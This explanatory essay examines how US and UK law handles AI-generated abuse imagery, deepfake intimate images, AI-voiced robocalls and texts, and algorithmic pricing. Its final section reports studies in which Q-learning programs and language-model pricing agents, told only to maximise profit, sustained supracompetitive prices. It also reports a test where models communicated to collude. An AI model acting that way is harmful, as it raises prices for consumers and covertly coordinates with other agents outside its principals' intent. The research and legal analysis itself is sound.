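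Two justices had warned that this answer might not last. Clarence Thomas wrote that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that images showed real children, the government might have a compelling interest in restricting a narrow category of otherwise lawful speech. Sandra Day O'Connor expected that computer images would soon make the ban on real material very hard to enforce. In a separate opinion in *Anderegg*, joined by Judge Kolar, Lee wrote that some experts think technology may have reached that point. He cited testimony from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports from technology companies, that AI images are a growing burden on law enforcement. He also cited a warning that offenders may disguise images of real abuse as computer-generated.

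Of the harms at issue, AI has most changed the difficulty of detection since 2002, because more realistic images are harder to tell from photographs. But that difficulty supports a ban only on images that people could mistake for photographs. The 2003 statute also covers cartoons, which don't make investigations harder. If the Supreme Court adopts Thomas's reasoning, it may therefore allow a ban on possessing photorealistic images while leaving cartoons protected.

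In the separate opinion, Lee also mentions a harm that the government didn't raise. Researchers found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. Lee suggests that demand for AI-generated material might increase demand for real material to train on, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. PACT's *Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, a response from a child-protection group, similarly describes such images as "not created in a vacuum".

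Developers may have collected illegal images by accident along with billions of other pictures, so the presence of those images in a dataset doesn't prove that anyone abused a child to supply it. To rely on *Osborne*, prosecutors would need evidence that people seek out real material to improve their models. The argument also wouldn't apply to a model whose developers had removed all such images. And if using a dataset that contained them were enough to make a model's output illegal, even its pictures of mountains would be illegal. Lee didn't try to settle these questions, because the record in the case didn't contain enough evidence. He asked the Supreme Court to provide guidance if an appropriate case comes up.

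### How other courts have ruled

The Eleventh Circuit had already read the precedents the same way, although its defendant lost. In *United States v. Ostrander* (2024), Judge Marcus wrote that the First Amendment protects possessing obscene virtual material at home as long as no real children are victimized. But police had seized Matthew Ostrander's devices when they arrested him in a supermarket café. Ostrander asked the court to strike down the whole provision, so he had to show that a substantial share of its applications were unconstitutional. Marcus thought few defendants would have only possessed the material at home. He also rejected a claim that the statute was too broad because it covers drawings an artist never intends to show anyone. That suggests his court wouldn't readily extend *Stanley* from keeping images to making them.

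Other judges have upheld possession charges. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), which involved an Iowa man who had Japanese comic books, Judge Gritzner accepted that people may keep obscene material at home but held that they have no right to possess obscene material that has moved in interstate commerce. The Seventh Circuit has now also rejected the claim that people have a right to possess such material, though its decision doesn't bind courts in Iowa.

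The Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* (2026) reports that a jury in Ohio convicted Cody Prater in February of receiving and possessing both real and AI-generated material. Before trial, the judge had refused to dismiss the charges, ruling that the First Amendment doesn't protect receiving or possessing obscene AI material that depicts child sexual abuse. A Homeland Security official said the verdict showed that "there is no distinction under the law" between real and AI-generated material. Six months later, the Seventh Circuit held in *Anderegg* that the law does distinguish between them for possession at home. Ohio is outside the Seventh Circuit, so the two rulings can coexist until a higher court resolves the conflict.

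Charges of receiving material have stronger legal support. *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), an unsigned opinion from the Eighth Circuit, upheld a conviction for receiving three obscene anime images. The court held that *Free Speech Coalition* doesn't help a defendant when prosecutors have to prove obscenity.

*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicts that *Anderegg* will reach the Supreme Court. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) wants the justices to clarify the law for generative AI. The Court could narrow *Stanley* so that it doesn't cover obscene images of children, or narrow *Free Speech Coalition* for images that look like photographs. Narrowing *Stanley* would affect drawings and comics made without AI.

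### Intimate images of adults

Laws against sharing intimate images without consent protect the person in the picture, who can lose a job or be harassed because of it. This harm requires a real victim, but a fake picture can do much of the same damage if people recognize her.

Early sexual imagery laws often required both a real photograph and a real victim. California's 2013 law at first applied only when the person who shared a picture had also taken it and both people had understood that it would stay private. Legislators amended it the following year to cover pictures that victims had taken of themselves. In England and Wales, a 2015 act made it a crime to disclose private sexual photographs or films in order to cause distress, but it excluded images that were private or sexual only because someone had altered them. A person who pasted an ex-partner's face onto a stranger's body therefore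 didn't commit this offense.

Sexual imagery laws that covered only real photographs left a gap even before generative AI, because people could already fake such images with ordinary editing software. But this took some skill, and the results were often unconvincing. Deepfake tools made convincing fakes easy to produce, and legislators began to change the laws' definitions. Virginia added falsely created images to its law in 2019, and New York added images created or altered by digital means in 2023.

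Congress followed in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent. The Act covers both authentic images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, AI or any other technological means, that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that person. Because the definition includes "any other" technological means, it also applies to images made with new kinds of generators.

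The Act sets somewhat different conditions for authentic and forged images. For an authentic image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew or should have known that the person shown expected privacy when it was taken or made. That test makes little sense for a forgery, because the event never took place, so prosecutors must instead show that the person didn't consent to publication. For both kinds, the publication must also be intended to cause harm or actually cause it, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. Publishing either kind of image of an adult carries a sentence of up to two years in prison. Online platforms must also remove reported images within 48 hours, a duty that took effect in May 2026.

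The "indistinguishable" requirement excludes some harmful images. A crude fake that nobody would take for a photograph isn't a digital forgery, even if everyone at the victim's workplace recognizes her in it. A publisher might also argue that a prominent "AI-generated" label makes a fake distinguishable from a real photograph. The label might prevent people from believing the image, but it wouldn't do much to reduce the victim's humiliation. Courts will have to decide whether to judge the picture alone or together with its label.

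The narrow wording has a constitutional reason. The highest courts of Illinois and Vermont upheld early intimate-image laws in 2019 largely because those laws protected privacy. A forgery doesn't reveal a private fact, so defenders of a law against forgeries have to rely more on the harm done by a false picture that others may believe. That argument is closer to the reasoning behind defamation law and is weaker for images that are obviously fake. The rulings against California's election deepfake laws show how strictly judges can treat bans on false content.

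Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* quotes the US attorney, who believed that an Ohio man named Strahler was the first person convicted under the Act. Prosecutors said he had harassed at least six adult women between December 2024 and June 2025 and had threatened to circulate images he had created. According to the Justice Department, he made over 700 images, some of real victims and some of animated people, and uploaded them to a site devoted to child sexual abuse. Most of the harassment predated the Act, so prosecutors could apply the new offense only to the last few weeks. Older laws on cyberstalking and obscenity covered other parts of his conduct.

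Congress limited the new crime to publishing images and threatening to publish them, so someone who makes a fake of a colleague and never shows it to anyone doesn't violate the Act. In England, it has been an offense since 2024 to share an image that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state without consent, and a 2025 act also made it a crime to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create one.

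The ban on creating images became more urgent when users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened another under the EU's Digital Services Act. Both laws require large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content. Regulators can therefore hold a company responsible for what its product lets thousands of users do, while laws on individual images usually require prosecutors to find each user.

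The American gap for possession comes from constitutional precedent rather than statutory wording. Since the 1990s, England and Wales have banned possession of indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The ban applies at home and doesn't require a real child. If Congress adopted the same wording, *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* would still prevent prosecutors from using it against someone like Anderegg for possession alone. That would change only if the Supreme Court reconsidered its precedents or the government produced the evidence of a direct connection to abuse that it lacked in 2002 and 2026.

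## Robocalls: one statute, three ways of defining the problem

The laws in the earlier cases prevent different harms, so it is hard to tell how much their wording alone matters. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) allows a closer comparison because it uses three different rules against one nuisance, unwanted phone calls. Americans still received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Some were legal and useful, such as pharmacy reminders.

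The U.S. Code's *Title 47 § 227* contains the three rules:

1. The dialer rule forbids calling a mobile phone without consent using an "automatic telephone dialing system". The Act defines this as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them.
2. The voice rule forbids calling a mobile or home phone without consent using an "artificial or prerecorded voice".
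3. The do-not-call rule protects people who object to "telephone solicitations". A solicitation is a "telephone call or message" meant to get someone to buy, rent or invest. Since 2003, people have been able to object by putting their number on a national registry.

The dialer and voice rules apply only to calls made with particular technology. The do-not-call rule covers only sales calls, but it is much closer to technology-neutral because it applies even if a salesperson dials by hand and speaks live. People can sue under any of the three rules, generally for up to $500 per violation, and a judge can triple that if the caller broke the rule willfully.

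### Dialing from a list

In 1991, some telemarketers used machines that dialed phone numbers at random or in sequence. The calls reached hospital rooms and emergency lines, and could tie up every line of a business with consecutive numbers. The statute's definition of a dialing system fit these machines well, but not a computer that dials numbers from a customer database.

Noah Duguid said he had never used Facebook, but he kept getting texts warning him that someone was trying to log in to an account (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Declines To Extend Telephone Consumer Protection Act’s Coverage*, 2021). He sued under the dialer rule and lost. In *Facebook v. Duguid*, the Supreme Court held that an autodialer must be able to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it calls. Facebook had texted numbers already in its database (Romoser, *Court says Facebook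 did not violate anti-spam law*, 2021).

The Court had good reason to read the definition narrowly, because if any device that stores and dials numbers were an autodialer, every smartphone would be one. But the resulting rule covers a technique that Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, calls "obsolescent". Some plaintiffs then argued that the definition should include software that picks numbers from a stored list in random order. Federal appeals courts rejected this argument because the number generator has to produce the phone numbers themselves.

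Companies had moved to stored lists long before they had chatbots, because a list of likely buyers is worth more than a list of random strangers. AI therefore didn't cause this gap, but AI agents that choose whom to contact from a database fall outside the rule for the same reason that Facebook's alerts did.

### A cloned president

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call from what sounded like President Biden. The voice told Democrats to stay home and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid someone to make the recording with AI voice-cloning software.

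On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the TCPA, ruled unanimously that the voice rule covers "current AI technologies that generate human voices". Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) notes that the rule applies even if a live agent on the call controls the voice so that the agent seems to be speaking. The FCC didn't need a new statute because Congress had written "artificial" without specifying how a machine must produce the voice, so the word could cover voice cloning as well as the speech synthesizers of 1991.

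The FCC, however, fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, because the calls displayed someone else's phone number. The act prohibits this if the caller intends to defraud or cause harm, and it would have applied equally if Kramer had hired an impressionist. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify caller ID information properly. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. He had argued that the primary wasn't a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize it.

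### Whether a conversational agent is like a recording

Kramer's call was a recording, so the voice rule would have covered it even without the word "artificial". Software that holds a conversation is a harder case. In November 2023 the FCC asked whether AI could make automated calls less of a nuisance by acting as the "functional equivalent" of a live agent, according to Hogan Lovells' *State Attorneys General Ask FCC to Clarify TCPA Requirements for AI Calls*.

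The Act's history gives this idea some support. A Senate committee complained in 1991 that automated calls could interact with people only in preprogrammed ways and didn't let the caller feel the frustration of the person who answered. An AI agent can answer questions and hang up when asked, so the complaint about interaction hardly applies to it, though the complaint about frustration still does.

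The state attorneys general replied that any AI technology that generates a human voice should count as an artificial voice. The Act's wording supports them, since "artificial or prerecorded" means that a voice can be artificial without being a recording.

They also have a strong practical argument based on call volume. If a salesperson costs $20 an hour and completes ten calls in that time, a company can make 10,000 calls for $20,000. If software can do the same work for 10 cents a call, the same budget covers 200,000. Congress could leave most live calls alone partly because wages limited how many a company could afford, and AI removes that limit. The FCC's 2024 ruling made no exception for software that works like a live agent.

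It may become harder to prove that a caller used AI at all. Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* describes a case that survived an early challenge because the plaintiff said the speaker's tone and cadence sounded unnatural. TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS* (2026) reports that a Kansas judge let another case proceed in June 2026 because the voicemails were nearly identical, which suggested a recording. A good voice model sounds natural and can word every message differently. Plaintiffs who get past the first stage can demand the caller's records, but they need some evidence to get that far.

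Such claims have begun to reach the courts. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed Texas class action alleging that a Michigan law firm and two affiliates used AI-generated calls to find clients.

### Messages that nobody hears

The voice rule covers only sound, and courts have rejected attempts to apply it to text messages. In *Risher v. Adecco* (2022), a federal court in California rejected the argument that a staffing company's chatbot had used an artificial voice when it sent text messages. The following year, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, held that "voice" covers only audible sounds. A woman named Soliman sued the sandwich chain Subway over a single text, claiming that an autodialer had sent it and that it used an artificial voice. The Second Circuit (2024) rejected both claims. In June 2026 a Texas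 judge dismissed a suit over "pre-recorded text messages" (TCPAWorld's *CASE DISMISSED* (2026)).

A chatbot can therefore use texts to do much of what an AI agent does by phone, and the voice rule won't apply. This is the kind of escape section 1 described, because the sender still reaches someone who doesn't want to hear from them. A text is less intrusive, though, because it doesn't make anyone stop and listen.

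Texts that carry sound are harder to classify. In October 2020 the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard a text with a video of Ivanka Trump. The video downloaded automatically but played only if he tapped it. The Ninth Circuit dismissed his case by two votes to one in January 2026 (*Howard v. Republican National Committee*). Judge Collins accepted that the text was a "call" and that the video contained a prerecorded voice. But the Act forbids people to "make" or "initiate" a call using such a voice, and he took these verbs to refer to how a call begins, which in Howard's case was with silent text.

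Judge Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the majority had added a requirement Congress never wrote. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief in the case, objected to the ruling in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026).

The decision could matter more for phone calls than for videos. Collins wrote that a live person may start a call and then ask whether the recipient will listen to a recording, because the call didn't begin with the recording. He also thought it would be absurd for the Act to ban recorded messages played to people on hold. The same reasoning might let a person say hello and hand the conversation to an AI agent. If each greeting takes ten seconds, one worker could start 360 calls an hour. The recipient in Collins's example has a choice, so a court could still object if the caller hands over without asking. But his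 reading of "make" doesn't obviously require the caller to ask.

### Texts to people on the do-not-call list

The do-not-call rule doesn't depend on the dialing equipment or the voice. According to the Congressional Research Service, advertisers may not call a number on the registry, even by hand, unless they have written consent or an existing business relationship with the person. But the rule covers only solicitations, and a political message isn't one, so the registry wouldn't have stopped the New Hampshire calls.

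In April 2026 an Arizona judge allowed part of a lawsuit over 350 text messages to proceed. The man who sued said a convenience store chain and a marketing company had sent them even though his number had been on the do-not-call registry since 2004. Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026) reports that the judge relied on "binding" Ninth Circuit precedent that the Act covers texts. At $500 each, the texts could cost the companies $175,000. It made no difference whether a person, a mailing program or a language model had written them.

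The table shows how the rules apply to someone who is on the registry, hasn't consented and has no existing relationship with the caller. It assumes the caller uses a stored list.

| Contact | Dialer rule | Voice rule | Do-not-call rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales call from a live person | No | No | Yes |
| Sales call from an AI voice agent | No | Yes, according to the FCC | Yes |
| Sales texts from an AI chatbot | No | No | Yes, but courts disagree about private suits |
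| Political call to a mobile phone in an AI voice | No | Yes, according to the FCC | No |

The disagreement over texts comes from the section that lets people sue. Congress defined a solicitation as a "call or message", but gave the right to sue to anyone who has received "more than one telephone call" in 12 months. For years the FCC's view that a text is a call settled the matter. Then the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts in private cases don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the Act, so judges had to decide what "telephone call" meant in 1991.

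Two judges reached opposite answers on whether a text message counts as a "call". In January 2026, a Texas judge found that dictionaries from the time of the statute defined "call" broadly enough to include texts, according to JD Supra's *Texts Are Calls Again*. In February, a Georgia judge dismissed a case about marketing texts from a flower company. Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows do-not-call claims* describes the split.

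In July the Seventh Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on the question. Blackstone Medical Services had texted people ads for home sleep tests and, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Unconsented Texts to DNC Numbers*, continued after they replied "STOP" or joined the registry. The court held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone* that the recipients couldn't sue over the texts under this section. It reasoned, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Aren't Calls*, that in 1991 a telephone call meant a voice call and text messaging was still a year away.

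The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Eichhorn and Desilme (2026) warn companies that the Act's other rules and state laws still apply. By Squire Patton Boggs's count, trial courts that treat texts as calls outnumber those that don't by at least two to one. But where *Steidinger* applies, the most technology-neutral of the three rules is now much weaker against texts, because Congress prohibited a broader range of conduct than it allowed people to sue over.

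Officials can still enforce the rule, but their enforcement is a poor substitute for private suits. The Congressional Research Service reports that illegal robocallers rarely pay their fines. The FCC can't go to court to collect them, so it refers cases to the Department of Justice, which actively pursued only two of the nine it received between January 2018 and November 2023.

### How secure the FCC's AI ruling is

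*McLaughlin* also weakens the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices. The year before *McLaughlin*, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges can still find an FCC ruling persuasive, but companies can no longer assume that courts will follow it.

Radley Bradford sued a pest-control company that had used recorded calls to his mobile phone to schedule inspections before renewing his contract. Since 2012 the FCC had required written consent for recorded marketing calls, and Bradford hadn't given any. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* that written consent wasn't necessary, because the Act requires only "prior express consent". A 1990 legal dictionary defined express consent as either spoken or written. The court found it enough that Bradford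 had given the company his number so it could contact him, had confirmed that it could call, and had never objected.

The decision also applies to AI voices. When the FCC ruled on them in 2024, marketers needed written consent to use one. Spoken consent is now enough in private suits in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Courts there could agree with the FCC about what counts as an artificial voice and still give people less protection from it.

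The core of the AI ruling will probably survive, because a computer-generated voice is "artificial" in the ordinary sense of the word. The Ninth Circuit first accepted the FCC's view of texts partly out of deference, then reconsidered the question without deference in *Howard* and reached the same conclusion. An FCC interpretation is most at risk where it adds something that isn't in the statute, as with written consent. The ruling's treatment of live agents may be more vulnerable than its core, since a judge could decide that someone who speaks through voice-changing software is still a live caller.

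### Proposals before the FCC and Congress

In 2024 the FCC proposed defining "AI-generated call" to cover text as well as voice, and requiring callers to tell people when a call uses AI (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024)). It also proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use technology to talk by phone. The voice rule is too broad here, because someone who can't speak and calls a friend with a speech synthesizer is using an artificial voice. A bill in Congress, the QUIET Act, would require robocallers to disclose that they are using AI to imitate a human. Putting the duty in a statute would protect it from the kind of challenge that succeeded in *Bradford*.

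In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to loosen the voice rule so it could make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones with an artificial voice, including an AI-generated one, without the recipient's consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) set a final comment date of 19 October, 15 days before the midterm elections. The do-not-call rule doesn't cover political calls, so this exemption would remove the main TCPA protection against AI-voiced campaign calls.

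FCC rules that took effect on 25 November already let a caller choose a single way for people to withdraw consent, such as a website, and ignore requests made any other way, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. The caller must disclose the method clearly. A pharmacy's AI agent could therefore understand "stop calling me" and have no duty under these rules to act on it.

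Other measures act on the phone network, so they work the same way whether the caller is a recording, a person or an AI agent. Phone companies must verify their customers' identities and digitally sign calls to show whether the displayed number is genuine. Signing covers only voice calls. The FCC declined to require it for texts because it thought the technology needed more study. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed stricter requirements for the database in which phone companies register their plans against robocalls.

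## Pricing software and the requirement of an agreement

Cartel law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but it doesn't prohibit high prices reached without an agreement. If the owners of two petrol stations on the same road agree over the phone to charge more, they have formed a cartel, and in the United States they could go to prison. If each owner only watches the other's sign and decides that a price war isn't worth starting, neither breaks the law, although drivers pay just as much. Pricing software can now help sellers reach the high price without an agreement, or with something that is hard to recognize as one.

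### Why cartel law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels since 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaties covers agreements between companies and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing but make no firm deal. The European wording is somewhat broader, so a company that tells a rival what it plans to charge next month may break the rule even if the rival promises nothing.

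US and EU courts still let companies watch their rivals and respond. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel conduct isn't a conspiracy by itself. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

Parallel prices often have innocent causes. When crude oil gets more expensive, every petrol station raises its prices. A court would also have trouble deciding what to order sellers to do instead. A shopkeeper can't forget a competitor's posted price, so to undo parallel pricing a judge would have to work out a competitive price and revise it whenever costs changed, which is a regulator's job.

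The law's tolerance of parallel pricing also did little harm as long as people found it hard to keep prices up without talking to each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that policy toward such "tacit collusion" is lenient partly for this reason. They cite early laboratory experiments in which tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, although some later experiments found more of it.

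Pricing software can make it easier for rivals to keep prices high without agreeing to do so. They can buy the same vendor's program, which may use all their data to recommend prices to each of them. Or each seller can run its own program, and the programs can learn separately that undercutting doesn't pay. Shared software leaves contracts and data flows that a court might treat as an agreement, but with separate programs the only evidence may be the prices themselves.

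### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. The figures below come from the demand model that Calvano and colleagues used, scaled up so that profits are in dollars. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of both businesses would choose.

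| Prices in one period | Profits |
|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22.30 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price, $1.92 | $33.70 each |
| One charges $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92 | $41.20 and $20.10 |

If the sellers meet only once, each does better by undercutting. If they meet every day, the other seller can respond. Suppose it charges the competitive price forever after any undercutting. The undercutter then gains $7.50 once and loses $11.40 in every later period. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next period, M the profit at the monopoly price, D the profit from undercutting and N the competitive profit. Staying at the high price pays if

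M / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ),

which is the same as

δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N) = 7.50 / 18.90 ≈ 0.40.

Sellers who change prices daily easily meet this condition, because a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. A single period at the competitive price costs the undercutter $11.40, which outweighs the $7.50 gain if δ is above about 0.66.

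A seller that cuts its price gains extra customers only until its rivals respond. A rival might take three months to notice the cut, but software that checks prices every five minutes can match it within minutes. Automated pricing can therefore discourage undercutting even if the software doesn't learn anything.

When the condition holds, sellers could keep prices high, but they still have to settle on a high price and trust each other to keep it. People in cartels usually do this by talking.

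To measure how far sellers get, Calvano and colleagues use a profit-gain index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index, Δ, is 0 under competition and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. If each seller in the example earns $32.00, it collects $9.70 of the possible $11.40 in extra profit, so Δ is 0.85. Because the index measures profit, it can overstate how far prices have risen. At $1.78, prices are about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but the sellers collect nearly 90% of the extra profit.

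### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues gave each of two simulated sellers a program that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each seller had charged. It kept a table of 3,375 estimates, one for the long-run profit from each price in each of the 225 possible situations. After every period it updated one of them:

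new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this period's profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight new experience gets. The program first chose prices at random and experimented less over time. It had no information about demand, no instruction to collude, and no way to communicate with the other program.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of settings and ran 1,000 simulated markets for each. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

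High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to collude, since a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier research in which programs kept prices high even though they had no memory and so couldn't retaliate against a price cut. They therefore waited until learning had finished and forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and both prices usually returned to their previous level within five to seven periods. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. They also made future profits count for much less in the programs' decisions, by lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35, and the profit gain dropped to 16%. So these programs mostly kept prices high because undercutting would have reduced their profits.

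### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 in nearly the same market. Two agents set prices in each of 300 periods. Each agent could see both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and it wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, price wars or the fact that its rival was a computer.

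The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set included repeated reminders that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profit, and the other included a note that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the one that stressed profit led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either set without thinking of collusion.

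To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting competitors lowered it by about as much. The notes therefore affected prices, though only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war.

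The evidence that these agents punished each other is weaker than it is for Q-learning. When one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was lower by about 1 cent on average under the instructions that stressed profit, and by about 0.2 cents under the other instructions. Some prices were above the monopoly level, which costs a seller money. The experiment clearly shows that language models can keep prices high, but it is less clear that they do so through a strategy an economist would call collusive. Buyers pay the higher price either way, but the difference matters in practice because a firm has reason to replace software that overcharges by mistake and no such reason if the software has found a profitable strategy.

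The paper's August 2026 version reports similar results with GPT-5.2. In these experiments, the agents could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues also mention a 2026 test by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Such messages could help a prosecutor prove an agreement, if a court accepts that software can make one on its owner's behalf.

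Real competitors are likely to differ more than two copies of GPT-4. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested the effect of such differences with agents built on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents "patient" by telling them to maximize profit over a long period, and made others short-sighted. The table gives prices relative to the competitive level, which is a different measure from the profit gain.

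| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

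Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly did, because the smaller model followed the larger one. The figure for three sellers is surprising because economists expect collusion to get harder with each added competitor. But the three agents took longer to settle on a price, and with five sellers the effect almost disappeared.

### How far the experiments apply to real markets

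In the middle of the range of settings, the Q-learning programs took 850,000 periods on average to learn, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Few firms would tolerate random experiments with their prices for that long. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. But what a program learned with one rival was of limited use with another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

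This objection largely doesn't apply to language models, because they have already learned much before anyone asks them to set a price. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment needed at most 300 periods, less than a year of daily price changes.

The objection that the simulated markets are too simple is harder to answer. Real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and customers whose tastes are hard to predict. Calvano and colleagues tested several such complications, but only one at a time. Letting a competitor enter and leave at random had the largest effect, reducing the profit gain to less than 60%. A firm may also cut its price only because its costs have fallen, and its rival can't easily tell this from an attempt to steal customers.

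*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Assad, Clark and colleagues, provides field evidence from German petrol stations. The researchers had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Keppo and colleagues report that the study found increased margins only where all the local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station should have gained even when its neighbor set prices by hand. The result fits the theory that pricing programs soften competition with each other, but it can't show whether they learned this separately or came from the same vendor.

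Companies have good reason to adopt such software in any case. According to Fish and colleagues, airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun using generative AI in pricing, as has Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace.

### RealPage and shared data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it under the Sherman Act. Landlords had given RealPage nonpublic daily data, such as which tenants had renewed, on what terms and at what rent. The government alleged that RealPage used these data to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors.

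The data could change a landlord's decision. An owner with ten empty apartments might cut the rent if she feared that the owner of the building next door was about to do the same. If the software's data show that the building next door is full and its tenants are renewing at higher rents, it can advise her to wait.

The Justice Department had to show an agreement, and it alleged two kinds. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, one of the landlords it sued, argues that landlords unlawfully shared sensitive information through RealPage. It also argues that each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its prices by using the software as designed, while understanding the likely effect. Landlords did not have to speak to one another to make such an agreement. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the government also alleged that RealPage monitored whether landlords followed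 its recommendations and tried to make them comply. RealPage denies wrongdoing and says its customers "always have 100% discretion" to reject a recommendation, as quoted in Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026).

RealPage and the government reached a settlement in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) restricts data from other owners' buildings according to how old they are, where they come from and how the software uses them:

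| Data from other owners' buildings | To recommend a rent | To train the models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-public, and less than 12 months old or from a current lease | No | No |
| Non-public, at least 12 months old and not from a current lease | Only for buildings with little data of their own | Yes, with limits |
| Public, such as advertised rents | Generally yes | Yes |

The models are not allowed to learn geographic differences below the state level. RealPage may train only one model on old data about other owners' rents, the one that predicts whether tenants will renew after they get an offer. If a building has less than two years of its own data, RealPage may also use data from buildings outside that building's metropolitan area.

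The settlement also covers some features of the software. If RealPage limits how fast a recommended rent can rise, it must let landlords apply the same limit to decreases. RealPage also may not use the same artificial demand curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area. This clause addresses a shared method rather than shared data, which most of the other clauses address.

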